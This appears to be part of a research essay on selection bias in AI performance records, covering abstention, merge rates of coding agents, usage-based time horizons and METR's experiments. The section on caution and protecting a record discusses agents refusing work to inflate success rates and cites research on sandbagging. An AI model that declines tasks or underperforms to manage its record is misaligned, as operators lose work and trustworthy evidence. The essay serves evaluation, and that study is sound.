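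Differences of this size can make equally knowledgeable models look very unequal. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 40, the first has a hallucination rate of 60%, so it gives 24 wrong answers and abstains on 16. The second has a rate of 10%, so it gives 4 wrong answers and abstains on 36. The first model is then right on 71% of the questions it attempts (60 of 84), and the second on 94% (60 of 64).

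*KGHaluBench* (2026), another test of factual knowledge, includes a real pair of this kind. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each answered correctly 38.8% of the time. Llama answered incorrectly 30% of the time and abstained on the rest, while Gemma answered incorrectly 59% of the time and almost never abstained. Counting only the questions each model attempted, Llama was right 56% of the time and Gemma 40%.

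Abstaining can reverse the ranking of leading models. The table combines the October figures with those for Claude Fable 5.2 from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Some entries are calculated from the test's net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The calculation ignores partially correct answers, so the last two columns are approximate.

| Model | Correct, as a share of all questions | Questions attempted | Correct, as a share of attempts |
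|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 91% | 87% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 83% | 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 63% | 93% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 50% | 96% |

Of the four models, Gemini 4 Argon has the best record on the questions it attempts but answers the fewest correctly overall. It may still be the best choice for someone who can look up whatever it leaves blank, but it is the worst choice for someone who needs an answer to every question.

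An operator can unintentionally change a model's willingness to answer by changing its reasoning effort. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate is 11% at high effort but 4% at medium effort. The rate also depends on the questions. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) put that model's rate at 15% on an older question set, nearly four times the later figure.

These results don't show how many of the skipped questions a model could have answered. *Know2Guess* (2026) comes closer to measuring this by mixing questions the model should answer with questions on which it should abstain. Among the small models it tested, Qwen3.5-9B abstained on 92% of the questions where it should have and on only 6% of the others. Qwen3-8B abstained on all of the questions where it should have, but also on 36% of the others. Llama-3-8B abstained on just 11% of the questions where it should have. Abstentions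 like Qwen3.5-9B's remove mostly failures from a record, whereas Qwen3-8B also skipped many questions it might have answered correctly.

### Agents that compete for jobs

In the tests so far, a model's results had no effect on what anyone offered it next. Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2026), in *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, built a simulated labour market, AI-Work, in which they do. In each round, an agent either trains to improve a skill or bids for jobs, listing the ones it wants in order of preference with a price for each. Every agent has a hidden skill level and a public reputation for each type of task. The platform scores each bid in proportion to

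q^0.6 / x^0.4

where q is the agent's reputation for that type of task and x is its price as a share of the client's budget. It then adds some random variation and matches agents to jobs.

After each job, the platform gives the work a quality score y between 0 and 1 and updates two running totals, r for good performance and s for bad:

new r = λr + y

new s = λs + (1 − y)

reputation = (r + Wa) / (r + s + W)

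The factor λ is below 1, so older results gradually lose weight. The term a is a typical reputation in the market, which gives newcomers a starting point, and W sets how much it counts. In one set of runs, Chiu and colleagues used λ = 0.85 and W = 1. With these values, r and s together settle at about 6.7, so the reputation is based on the equivalent of fewer than seven jobs. If a is 0.5, an agent that always delivers quality of 0.9 ends up with a reputation of 0.85. One complete failure would cut that to 0.73, and recovering half of the loss would take four or five normal jobs. The agent therefore has a reason to avoid risky work, and the formula leaves out jobs it doesn't bid for.

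Eight language models competed against two simple fixed strategies for 100 rounds. GPT-OSS-120B took the largest share of the market, 15%, mainly by undercutting the others, with winning bids that averaged 55% of the client's budget. Gemini 2.5 Flash spent 13% of its rounds training and had the highest average reputation, but won only 11% of the market with bids averaging 73% of the budget. Under the scoring rule, cutting a bid from 73% to 55% of the budget helps as much as raising reputation by about a fifth. GPT-5 came second in market share despite a fairly poor reputation. Llama 4 Maverick never trained and did worse than both fixed strategies.

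In the main runs, agents received their full price regardless of the quality of their work, so quality mattered only through its effect on reputation. Tying pay to quality made agents train more, while revealing the previous round's winning prices led them to undercut one another and train less.

The simulation allows little of the selection bias that matters most here. In the main runs, Chiu and colleagues generated work quality from the agent's skill at that type of task, so an agent couldn't improve its reputation by picking the easier jobs within a type. It could stick to types it was good at, but that would show in its separate reputations for each type. Agents that trained also took a test that counted towards their reputation, so part of the evidence did not come from jobs they had chosen.

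Selecting tasks requires an agent to assess its own skills accurately, and competing agents whose reasoning included such an assessment tended to earn more. So did agents that thought about their rivals and planned ahead. A prompt that encouraged all three habits gave agents 1.5 times the market share they had with standard prompts. In a market where jobs of the same type varied in difficulty, an agent could also use its knowledge of its own skills to choose easy ones.

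### Caution and protecting a record

A cautious refusal and one meant to protect a track record can look identical in a log, but a cautious agent bases its decision on what the operator could gain or lose. If a success gains the operator g and a failure loses l, a task is worth attempting when the chance of success is above l / (g + l). For the $1 contracts, that threshold is 50%. It rises to 90% if a failure loses nine times what a success gains, and falls close to zero for a draft that a person can throw away. An agent protecting a 90% success rate would refuse to write the draft if it had a 60% chance of getting it right, even though the operator would gain from the attempt.

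An operator could test whether an agent declines tasks to protect its record by offering it similar tasks and telling it which results will count towards a promotion. A cautious agent should decline equally often whether or not the result counts, while an agent protecting its record should decline less often when it doesn't.

None of the work above made that comparison. In the contract experiment and AA-Omniscience, the instructions told models to decline when unsure, so their refusals aren't evidence that they were trying to look good. Claude Code's pauses are mostly ordinary requests for information or a decision. Agents in AI-Work have an incentive to protect their reputation, but the strategies Chiu and colleagues describe are mainly low prices and training. These studies contain no clear example of a model turning down work to protect its record, though they weren't designed to find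 one.

Indirect evidence suggests that models could choose tasks to raise their success rates if they had a reason to. In the contract experiment, their decisions closely followed the stated payoffs and their own estimates of success. A model told that its permissions depended on its success rate might therefore decline more tasks, but overconfidence would make its choices less accurate. If it accepted only tasks it thought it had at least a 90% chance of completing, its success rate could easily be well below 90%. Barkan and colleagues make a similar point about sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores below its ability. To hit a chosen score, the model has to predict which questions it can answer, so an overconfident model would score below its target, probably by enough for evaluators to notice.

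Training could produce the same pattern even in a model with no concern for its record. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the company's main ranking of models gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to a low hallucination rate, so a developer can gain by training a model to abstain. That seems reasonable for factual questions, where a wrong answer is often worse than none. But if a developer rewarded an agent only for its success rate on accepted tasks, training would favour declining any doubtful task, even when a failed attempt would have done the operator almost no harm.

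## Merge rates of coding agents

Coding agents do much of their work in public, so outsiders can study their track records on a scale that is impossible for most other agents. These records consist of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a software project's code. A contributor prepares a change on a separate copy of the code and asks the project's maintainers to merge it into the main version. Maintainers can run tests, comment and ask for revisions before they merge the request or close it unmerged. A contributor can also open a request as a draft to show unfinished work. On GitHub, the main site for such projects, nobody can merge a draft until someone marks it as ready.

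An agent's merge rate is the number of its pull requests that were merged divided by some count of its pull requests, and many people read it as the agent's success rate. The measure is appealing because the agent's maker does not grade the work. Russo's *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) reports that AIDev, the public dataset used in most of the research, holds 930,292 pull requests by five agents in 116,211 repositories. But developers chose which tasks to give each agent, and they often saw the result before the public did.

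### Five agents compared by task type

Pinna, Gong and colleagues (2026) asked in *Comparing AI Coding Agents* whether differences in merge rates reflect the agents or their tasks. They started with AIDev's 33,596 pull requests in repositories with at least 100 GitHub stars. They kept only closed requests that were in repositories with permissive licences and had a review or comment from someone other than the request's creator. That left 7,156 requests from December 2024 to July 2025. A language model had already sorted these by type of task.

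| Agent | Requests | Merge rate | New features | Bug fixes | Documentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 2,002 | 77.9% | 28.9% | 28.3% | 11.3% |
| Cursor | 569 | 74.5% | 33.2% | 25.1% | 16.9% |
| Claude Code | 139 | 71.9% | 52.5% | 22.3% | 9.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,194 | 68.0% | 29.2% | 41.6% | 8.6% |
| Devin | 2,252 | 61.6% | 41.5% | 25.7% | 11.4% |

The last three columns show each type's share of the agent's requests. Across all agents, the merge rate was 82.1% for documentation, 66.1% for new features, 66.0% for bug fixes and 55.4% for performance improvements. An agent that mostly wrote documentation could therefore have a higher overall merge rate than one that mostly built features, even if it was worse at both.

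To rule this out, Pinna and colleagues compared each pair of agents within each task type, leaving out pairs where either agent had fewer than ten requests. This gave 64 tests, about three of which would look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they divided the threshold by 64. Six differences remained significant. On bug fixes, Codex, Cursor and Copilot each beat Devin, and Codex and Cursor each beat Copilot. On new features, Codex beat Devin.

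On tests, meaning requests that add or change a project's automatic checks, Devin's merge rate was 64.7% and Codex's was 59.6%, although Devin was 16 points behind overall. I wouldn't conclude that Devin writes better tests, because this difference was not among the six and it depends on whether requests had to have a review. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used the same 100-star dataset without requiring a review, and reported merge rates of 84% for Codex on 2,029 test requests and 50% for Devin on 117.

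The ranking on bug fixes is much more stable. Codex's merge rate was 83.0% and Devin's was 45.6% in the filtered data, compared with 82% and 43% in the full set.

Timing accounts for some of Devin's deficit. Its merge rate rose by about 0.8 points a week over 32 weeks, even as new features became a larger share of its work. Codex appears only in the last 12 weeks. In the 11 weeks that all five agents shared, Pinna and colleagues found merge rates of 68.0% for Devin and 79.9% for Codex, which narrows the gap from 16 points to 12.

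### Giving every agent the same task mix

Direct standardisation answers the question of task mix with a single number per agent. It takes one common task mix and calculates what each agent's merge rate would be on it, given the agent's own rate for each type of task:

standardised rate = (share of type 1 × rate on type 1) + (share of type 2 × rate on type 2) + …

The correction in the 100-task example was this kind of calculation. It applied the agent's success rates on easy and hard tasks to the full pool.

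Pinna and colleagues' figures allow a simple version with two types, bug fixes and everything else. Codex's overall rate of 77.9%, with 28.3% of requests being fixes at 83.0%, implies 75.9% on everything else. The same step gives 67.1% for Devin. Fixes make up 31.2% of all requests in the study, so the standardised rates are

Codex: 0.312 × 83.0 + 0.688 × 75.9 = 78.1%

Devin: 0.312 × 45.6 + 0.688 × 67.1 = 60.4%

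The gap grows slightly, from 16.3 points to 17.7. Cursor, at 80.4% on fixes, goes from 74.5% to 75.0%.

The larger dataset allows a fuller calculation because Rahman and colleagues list every agent's requests and merge rate for ten task types. The recorded rates below come from *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026). The common mix is the share of each task type among all agents' requests combined. Claude Code had no requests for code style, a rare type, so its standardised rate leaves that type out.

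| Agent | Requests | Recorded merge rate | Standardised merge rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 21,799 | 82.6% | 82.8% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65.2% | 64.7% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Devin | 4,827 | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GitHub Copilot | 4,970 | 43.0% | 42.8% |

The task mix explains none of Codex's lead over Copilot, which is 39.6 points before standardisation and 40.0 points after. The common mix resembles Codex's own because Codex supplied 65% of the requests, but using Copilot's mix, with twice the share of bug fixes, would still leave Codex with a merge rate of about 83%. The lead persists because Codex is ahead of Copilot on every task type, by between 23 and 47 points, and the agents' task mixes aren't different enough to matter much.

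This only rules out the task types as labelled, because one agent may still have got the easier bug fixes.

### Where developers use the agents

Maintainers differ in how readily they merge, so the choice of repository also affects an agent's record. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examines closed pull requests in popular Python repositories up to November 2025. Among repositories with at least two requests from a given agent, the merge rate was about 91% for Codex, 79% for Claude Code and 70% for Copilot. Using a statistical model that gave each repository its own baseline, the paper estimated rates for an average repository of 73.5% for Codex, 84.3% for Claude Code and 59.6% for Copilot.

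Codex's lead over Copilot shrank from 20 points to 14, and Claude Code moved ahead of Codex, though chance could explain Claude Code's lead. Accounting for the repository changed the comparison far more than accounting for the task type did.

Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?*, found a clearer reversal. They examined 349,156 requests, opened between January 2025 and May 2026, to change the files that set up servers, networks and access rights. Developers often submit an agent's work under their own names, so the agent can be detected only from traces in the saved changes. These "silent" requests had a merge rate of 87.4%, compared with 78.9% for requests with no sign of an agent. But when compared within the same repository and adjusted for size, tool and month, the silent requests had a merge rate 4.0 percentage points lower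 than the human ones.

Developers apparently used agents where merging was easier. Human requests had a merge rate of 86.2% in repositories that also received silent agent requests and 75.6% elsewhere. Requests that openly came from an agent did even worse. In a smaller sample of about 212,000 requests, their merge rate was 8.4 percentage points lower than that of human requests in the same repository, and adjusting for the type of change did not alter the gap.

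In 280 repositories that received pull requests from both agents and people, Russo found that the variation between repositories in rejection was about 2.4 times as large for agents' pull requests as for people's. A good merge rate in one company's repositories is therefore weak evidence about how the agent would do in another's.

### Work that fails before anyone opens a request

Logicstar's *Agents in the Wild*, a website that tracks agents on GitHub, warns against using merge rates to judge quality because agents open pull requests at different stages. Copilot opens a draft pull request without waiting for approval, while Codex opens one only after a person has approved the work. If a developer dislikes Codex's result and discards it, the attempt never enters the public record. This raises the merge rate, just as handing back failing tasks midway does, and task labels can't correct it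 because the missing attempts have no entries to label.

Codex's recorded merge rate is 82.6%, and Copilot's is 43.0%. If developers discarded 48% of Codex's results before opening a pull request, and none of Copilot's, the two agents would have the same number of merges per task, and the discarding would explain Codex's whole lead. A 48% share seems high, but nobody has published the actual figure.

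Barrak and colleagues compared each agent's merge rate when a developer submitted its work with its rate when the agent opened the pull request itself. Copilot's rates were 86.6% and 70.3%. Devin's were 65.9% and 42.8%, though the 65.9% is based on only 88 pull requests. Claude Code's two rates differed by less than two percentage points. Copilot's 16-point difference can't all be attributed to private review, since developers may also use the two routes for different tasks, but it is larger than many of the gaps people cite between agents.

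Drafts can also distort conclusions about what makes an agent succeed. *Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined AIDev requests containing a line that credits a co-author, usually a person. Requests with the line had a merge rate of 53.8%, compared with 79.8% for those without it. This gap, which makes human help look harmful, arose because Codex, which has a high merge rate, almost never adds the line, while Copilot and Devin nearly always do. Among Copilot's requests alone, the pattern reversed (47.4% with the line and 6.2% without), an example of Simpson's paradox.

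The 41-point difference in Copilot's merge rate also doesn't show that a co-author raised its chances by that much. More than half of its requests without a co-author were explicitly drafts, and excluding those raises that group's merge rate from 6.2% to 13.3%. When Yu and colleagues compared only requests with several rounds of saved changes in the same repository, the difference fell to 4.8 points, which could easily be chance. That comparison included just 38 requests without a co-author, so a moderate benefit remains possible.

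### Why Copilot has so many merge rates

Published merge rates for Copilot's coding agent range from 43% to over 80%. Most of the figures check out, but they count different things.

Ehsani and colleagues' 43.0% merge rate is based on all 4,970 of the agent's requests in the 100-star dataset, including those still open, of which 2,139 were merged. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues, 2026) reports 55.0% for the same agent in the same dataset, but counts only the 3,891 closed requests. That rate also works out to 2,139 merges, so the 12-point difference comes entirely from excluding the 1,079 open requests.

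Both treatments of those open requests are slightly wrong. The first counts them as failures, though many were only weeks old, and the second assumes that they would turn out like the closed ones. The worst-case bounds for missing outcomes put the merge rate between 43.0%, if maintainers never merged any of the open requests, and 64.7%, if they merged them all.

Pinna and colleagues got a merge rate of 68.0% for Copilot because they filtered its requests. They counted only the 2,194 that were closed and had a review or comment from someone other than the creator, which excludes drafts that nobody looked at. The same filter lowers Codex's rate from 85.8% of closed requests to 77.9%, because it removes the many Codex requests that developers merged without comment. It keeps 44% of Copilot's requests but only 9% of Codex's. Codex's lead over Copilot shrinks from 31 points to 10, whereas standardising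 the task mix had changed the lead by less than one point. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) required at least 500 stars and some human involvement in the review, and found a merge rate of 58.7%.

The date and the choice of repositories explain the remaining differences. Willison's October 2025 blog post *aavetis/PRarena* counted 152,000 merges among 247,000 Copilot pull requests, or 61.5%. Like Ehsani and colleagues' 43.0%, this rate includes open requests, but it covers two more months and public repositories of any popularity. Logicstar found that agents' merge rates fall considerably in more popular repositories, so the 100-star threshold probably accounts for much of the gap, though these counts don't show how much.

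Logicstar reports a merge rate of 77.4% for Copilot, well above Willison's, but counts only closed pull requests (199,988 merged out of 258,260). Dividing by all 320,077 opened pull requests gives 62.5%, almost the same as Willison's rate.

| Merge rate | Source | Requests counted | Repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43.0% | Ehsani and colleagues | All opened | 100 or more stars |
| 55.0% | Nakashima and colleagues | Closed | 100 or more stars |
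| 58.7% | Peralta and colleagues | Closed, not reviewed by bots alone | 500 or more stars |
| 61.5% | Willison | All opened | All public |
| 68.0% | Pinna and colleagues | Closed, with a review or comment from someone else | 100 or more stars, permissive licence |
| 77.4% | Logicstar | Closed | All public |

Leaving out drafts raises the rate further. PR Arena, the leaderboard that Willison's post describes, plots one success rate for all pull requests and another for those marked as ready. Nobody can merge a draft, so leaving out drafts removes only unmerged requests, and the "ready" rate can never be lower than the overall rate. The "ready" rate is a fair measure of finished work, but it omits tasks the agent didn't finish.

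For decisions about permissions, the most useful denominator would be every task that someone gave the agent. Copilot opens a draft pull request at the start of a task, so its merge rate over all opened pull requests is fairly close to a rate over all assigned tasks, but there is no public equivalent for Codex.

### What happened to rejected requests

Merge rates over closed pull requests count every unmerged request as a failure, but often nobody had found anything wrong with the code. Peralta and colleagues read the comments, test results and closing events of 353 rejected agent requests. Of these, 126 (35.7%) had an observable technical failure, such as a failed test or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work. Another 110 (31.2%) were closed for workflow reasons: they duplicated another request, had been replaced by a newer one, or had been inactive. The remaining 117 (33.1%)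 had no recorded reason.

Other samples look similar. Ehsani and colleagues examined 600 rejected requests and found that 38% had received no meaningful human response, 23% were duplicates and 17% had failed automatic tests. Nakashima and colleagues found no explicit feedback on 67.9% of 654 rejections, and the share was nearly as high for human requests (62.4%) as for agents' (69.0%). Devin's settings allow it to close its requests after a week without activity, and inactivity accounted for about a third of its rejections.

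The reasons for rejection differ enough between agents to affect how their merge rates compare. In Peralta and colleagues' sample, 48% of Codex's rejections showed a technical failure, compared with 24% of Devin's. In their larger dataset of 9,799 pull requests, Codex has a merge rate of 71% and Devin 54%. If we apply the sample's shares to that dataset and exclude rejections for workflow reasons, the rates become 75% and 68%. If we also exclude unexplained rejections, they become 84% and 83%.

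The gap could be 17 points, 7 points, or almost nothing, depending on what counts as a failure. The last pair of figures probably overstates how well both agents did, because a maintainer may ignore a bad pull request instead of explaining what is wrong with it. The shares also come from only 113 Codex rejections and 153 Devin rejections.

A merge rate can also overstate an agent's performance, because some requests are merged only after a reviewer has helped correct them. Peralta and colleagues inspected 364 merged requests and found that in 15.4% of them a reviewer had either given feedback that led to revisions or changed the code directly. This was true of 29 of Copilot's 49 merged requests, 25 of Devin's 107 and only 1 of Codex's 167. A promotion rule that counts corrections, like the one in *The Digital Apprentice*, would treat most of Copilot's merges as corrected outputs, while a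 merge rate counts them as full successes.

### Merge rates and reviewers in 2026

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) lists June 2026 merge rates of 91.5% for Claude Code, 87.1% for Codex, 80.5% for Copilot, 66.4% for Cursor and 61.3% for Devin. Google's Jules was at 43.3%, though Logicstar's earlier table had it at 93.0%. The 50-point drop probably results more from how the two sites find and count pull requests than from Jules itself. Amplifying warns that some of its counts can change by 30% to 40% from one run to the next.

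Amplifying also checked who had reviewed 230 merged agent requests from May and early June, in repositories that had at least ten stars or belonged to an organisation. A human other than the author had reviewed 55.7% of them. The share was 87.5% for Cursor, 78.3% for Copilot, 38.7% for Codex and 33.3% for Claude Code. These percentages are rough because there were so few requests per agent, but two of the agents with the highest merge rates were also among those whose requests were least often reviewed by someone other than the author.

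Many agent requests already received little or no review in 2025. In Russo's data, 39.7% of them drew a review or comment from an account other than the author's, and 57.7% of those that were merged were merged within six minutes. Rahman and colleagues found no review comments on 98.2% of Codex's requests. The person who chose the task therefore often also decided whether it had succeeded. A quick merge doesn't prove that nobody read the code, since the developer may have checked it privately first.

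Whether this has improved depends on who counts as a reviewer. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of merged agent requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the human level of about 14% by early 2026. But in 40.1% of agent requests, only the developer who had started the agent reviewed the work. The equivalent figure for human requests was 21.5%. Agents' work gets more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not. This probably also explains why Amplifying still found so many merges without an outside reviewer.

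Later problems with the code can partly test whether these approvals were sound. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed 37,623 requests by five agents and by people from December 2024 to July 2025. It found that developers later reversed 6.1% of Codex's requests, about half the rate for human requests. This is some evidence that careless approval does not fully explain Codex's high merge rate. However, developers reverse a change only when someone notices a fault, and small, easy changes would also have fewer faults to notice.

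## Tasks people bring to AI and tasks they withhold

Developers' choices of task affect the merge rates of coding agents, and people make similar choices when they decide whether to do a task themselves or give it to an AI system. They tend to hand over the tasks that suit AI, which can make it look better or worse than it is, depending on which tasks a researcher sees. Anthropic's usage data cover the tasks that people brought to its model, Claude, but not those they thought it would fail. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran an experiment in which developers might have to work without AI, and many withheld tasks for which they wanted it.

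### The 50% time horizon

METR's best-known measure is a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a person, not how long the model runs. METR times human testers on a fixed set of tasks, runs the model on the same tasks, and works out the length at which its success rate falls to 50%. Because the set is fixed, users can't raise the result by withholding hard tasks from the model.

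*The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic published that January, gives a comparable figure for everyday use. Appel and colleagues sampled a million conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, and a million requests to its API, which businesses mostly use to build Claude into their own software. The samples come from one week in November 2025, when the main model was Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each transcript, Claude estimated how long a person would have needed to do the task alone and judged whether the task had been completed successfully. Appel and colleagues grouped the transcripts using O*NET, a US government catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and fitted a straight line to the groups' success rates and estimated human times.

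| Source of the tasks | Who chose them | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| METR's software tests | METR | about 2 hours |
| Claude's API | Mostly businesses | 3.5 hours |
| Claude.ai | Mostly consumers | about 19 hours |

On the API, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. On Claude.ai, it fell so slowly that Appel and colleagues had to extrapolate to estimate the task length at which it would reach 50%.

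That makes the 19-hour horizon very uncertain. The average Claude.ai conversation involved a task of 3.1 hours and had a 67% chance of success. If the line runs through that point, it drops by only about 1.1 percentage points per hour of task length. A drop of 0.8 points per hour would put the horizon at 24 hours, and 1.4 points would put it at 15.

The API figure of 3.5 hours depends on how the tasks are counted. API requests were for tasks averaging 1.7 hours, and 49% of requests succeeded. A straight line fitted to individual requests would pass through that point, so it would cross 50% slightly below 1.7 hours, which is less than METR's figure. Appel and colleagues presumably got a higher figure because they fitted the line to types of task, and a rare type could count as much as a common one.

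### Choosing tasks or splitting them

In *New building blocks for understanding AI use*, its summary of the report, Anthropic (2026) gives two reasons why its horizons are longer than METR's. Users bring tasks they are fairly confident will work, and they can break a long task into steps and correct Claude along the way. Either reason could account for the whole difference.

Suppose a 19-hour project has ten steps, and Claude has an 80% chance of completing each. Without help, it would complete all ten about 11% of the time. If the user notices five out of every six failed steps and asks Claude to try them again, with the same 80% chance of success, each step succeeds 93% of the time and the whole project succeeds 50% of the time.

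Selection alone can produce the same figure, even if users give Claude no help. Out of 1,000 such projects, Claude would complete 107 alone and fail at 893. If users bring all of the 107 but only 12% of the 893, the record shows 107 successes and 107 failures, a 50% success rate. Users would need very good judgment to choose that well. The API's horizon requires much less selection. If Claude would succeed at 40% of all 3.5-hour tasks, users would only have to leave out a third of the failures to raise the recorded success rate to 50%.

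Researchers can't distinguish these two cases using the conversations alone, because half of the 19-hour projects succeed in both. They would have to learn about the projects that users kept for themselves, or have Claude attempt the same projects with and without a user's corrections. Anthropic's sample includes neither kind of data. Without a count of the withheld tasks, researchers can't even calculate worst-case bounds.

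The success rate was 18 points lower in API traffic, which Anthropic could analyse only as single requests and replies with no later corrections, than on Claude.ai. Appel and colleagues suggest that back-and-forth conversation may be one reason. But they also note that businesses choose tasks suited to automation, while Claude.ai users choose tasks that could benefit from discussion. This difference in task mix makes the gap hard to interpret. Some API requests are also steps in a longer exchange, and a step can succeed even if the larger task fails.

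METR's tests also differ from Anthropic's data in that they cover mostly software, and METR measured how long the tasks took humans, while Anthropic had Claude estimate those times.

Claude also judged its own success. Anthropic compared these judgments with a human researcher's on a small set of transcripts and considers them a reliable but rough guide. Even a small error would matter, because the fitted lines are so flat. On the API, the success rate falls by a little over 3 percentage points per hour of task length. If Claude's judgments were 5 points too generous at every length, the true API horizon would be about 2 hours, the same as METR's, and the Claude.ai horizon would drop from 19 hours to about 14.

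A better model wouldn't necessarily have a longer horizon in data like these, because users may bring it harder versions of the same tasks. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) contains some evidence that they do. Across about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, the average session's estimated value, based on what the work would cost on a freelance marketplace, rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. Success rates in sessions that produced code rose over the same months, but they would probably have risen more if the work had stayed the same.

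### Why experienced users succeed more often

If people learn what Claude does well, experienced users should choose tasks that suit it better, and that alone would raise their success rates. In *Learning curves*, the March 2026 edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) tried to separate this effect from skill in using the model. It compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with everyone else in February data. The experienced users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, again by Claude's own judgment.

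Anthropic then added task fixed effects, which give each type of task its own baseline success rate:

chance of success = baseline for this type of task + b × (1 if the user is experienced, 0 if not)

The number b is the experienced users' advantage over newer users on the same type of task. The types were narrow; one was financial analysis, valuation and modelling for specific companies. Comparing users within these types reduced the advantage to about 3 points.

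A simplified example shows how the mix of tasks could account for the other 2 points. Suppose there are only two types of task, and newer users bring equal numbers of each. They succeed on 75% of the first type and 55% of the second, so their overall success rate is 65%. Experienced users succeed on 78% and 58%, but 60% of their tasks are of the first type, so their overall rate is 70%. The raw gap is 5 points, but the gap within each type is 3 points, and the other 2 come from the difference in task mix.

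Experienced users' lead in success rate shrank when Anthropic compared similar tasks, so on balance they must have chosen types of task at which Claude did better. This is a little surprising, because they brought more work requests and fewer personal ones, and their prompts took more education to understand. In the November data, Claude had succeeded slightly less often on college-level tasks (66%) than on those requiring less than a high school education (70%). Evidently, how advanced a task sounds does not reliably indicate whether Claude will complete it.

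After further controls for the model, the country and whether the conversation was for work, study or personal use, the advantage rose to about 4 points. Differences in these factors had apparently masked a small part of it.

Fixed effects remove differences between types of task but not differences within a type. Financial modelling for a company could mean checking one ratio or valuing a merger. If experienced users have learned to do the merger valuations themselves, their success rate with AI is higher within that type, and the difference is counted in the formula as an effect of experience. The same problem arises when an agent can distinguish two kinds of "hard" task that share a label. Learning to write better instructions and learning what not to ask for would both produce a positive b.

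The comparison also leaves out people who stopped using Claude. Suppose half of all new users succeed 60% of the time and the other half 70%, for an average of 65%. If three-quarters of the less successful half give up within six months, those who remain average 68%, a 3-point gain even though no one has improved. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility and expects to separate it from learning as it collects more data. Following the same people over time would help, but it wouldn't show which tasks they had stopped bringing to Claude.

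In its study of Claude Code sessions, Anthropic made a similar comparison by expertise, among sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group. It also used a stricter measure, "verified success", which required evidence such as passing tests or saved code as well as a favourable judgment. By this measure, 15% of sessions with novices succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions with users at the intermediate level or above. Anthropic says that its controls only "partially address" the worry that experts pick different tasks. Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript of the same session, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or the other way round, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

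The June 2026 edition of the index (Anthropic, 2026) does not report a new time horizon. It adds a survey of about 9,700 users, which could in principle show what people don't bring to Claude. But the analysis excludes anyone with fewer than five sessions in the period, which probably removes many people who tried Claude and found it unhelpful.

### Tasks developers didn't want to do without AI

METR's developer experiments measure how much AI changes the time a task takes. In the first, as Willison reported at the time, 16 experienced open-source developers worked on their own projects in early 2025 and took 19% longer when they could use AI. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a second experiment, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers, 143 code repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers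 had taken part in the first.

Developers chose a task from their own work, described it and submitted it. METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on it, and the developers recorded how long it took. The table gives the estimated change in time when AI was allowed, so a negative figure means AI saved time.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
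| Second experiment, original developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second experiment, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

The two later estimates suggest a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR (2026) considers them very weak evidence of the speedup's size and thinks they are probably too low, because of who took part and which tasks they submitted.

A growing share of developers said they wouldn't want to do half their work without AI, and some stayed out of the experiment for that reason. The developers who stayed out probably expected the most from AI. Only 10 of the original 16 developers returned, so part of the change from +19% to −18% may come from who was willing to take part again.

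Of the developers who took part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take them 20 hours but that AI could finish in 2. Another compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main cause of the selection, but that the lower pay probably contributed. A developer who expects to lose 18 hours by submitting a task has little reason to submit it at either rate.

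### Why random assignment didn't solve the problem

Random assignment makes the comparison between tasks with and without AI fair, because neither group is easier on average. But the comparison covers only the tasks that developers submitted, and METR wanted to know the effect of AI on all of the developers' work.

Suppose the developers have 100 tasks of similar length. AI would cut the time by 5% on 70 of them and by 60% on the other 30, so the average saving is 21.5%. The developers recognise the 30 and withhold 24 of them. METR receives the remaining 76 tasks, 70 with a saving of 5% and 6 with a saving of 60%, which average 9.3%. A perfectly run experiment on those 76 tasks would on average find a saving of 9.3%, no matter how METR divides them.

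The covariance formula for success rates also applies to time savings. The covariance is negative here, as it is for an agent that avoids easy tasks, because developers were less likely to submit tasks on which AI would save more time. An operator who assigns work to an agent at random faces the same problem if someone has already filtered the queue.

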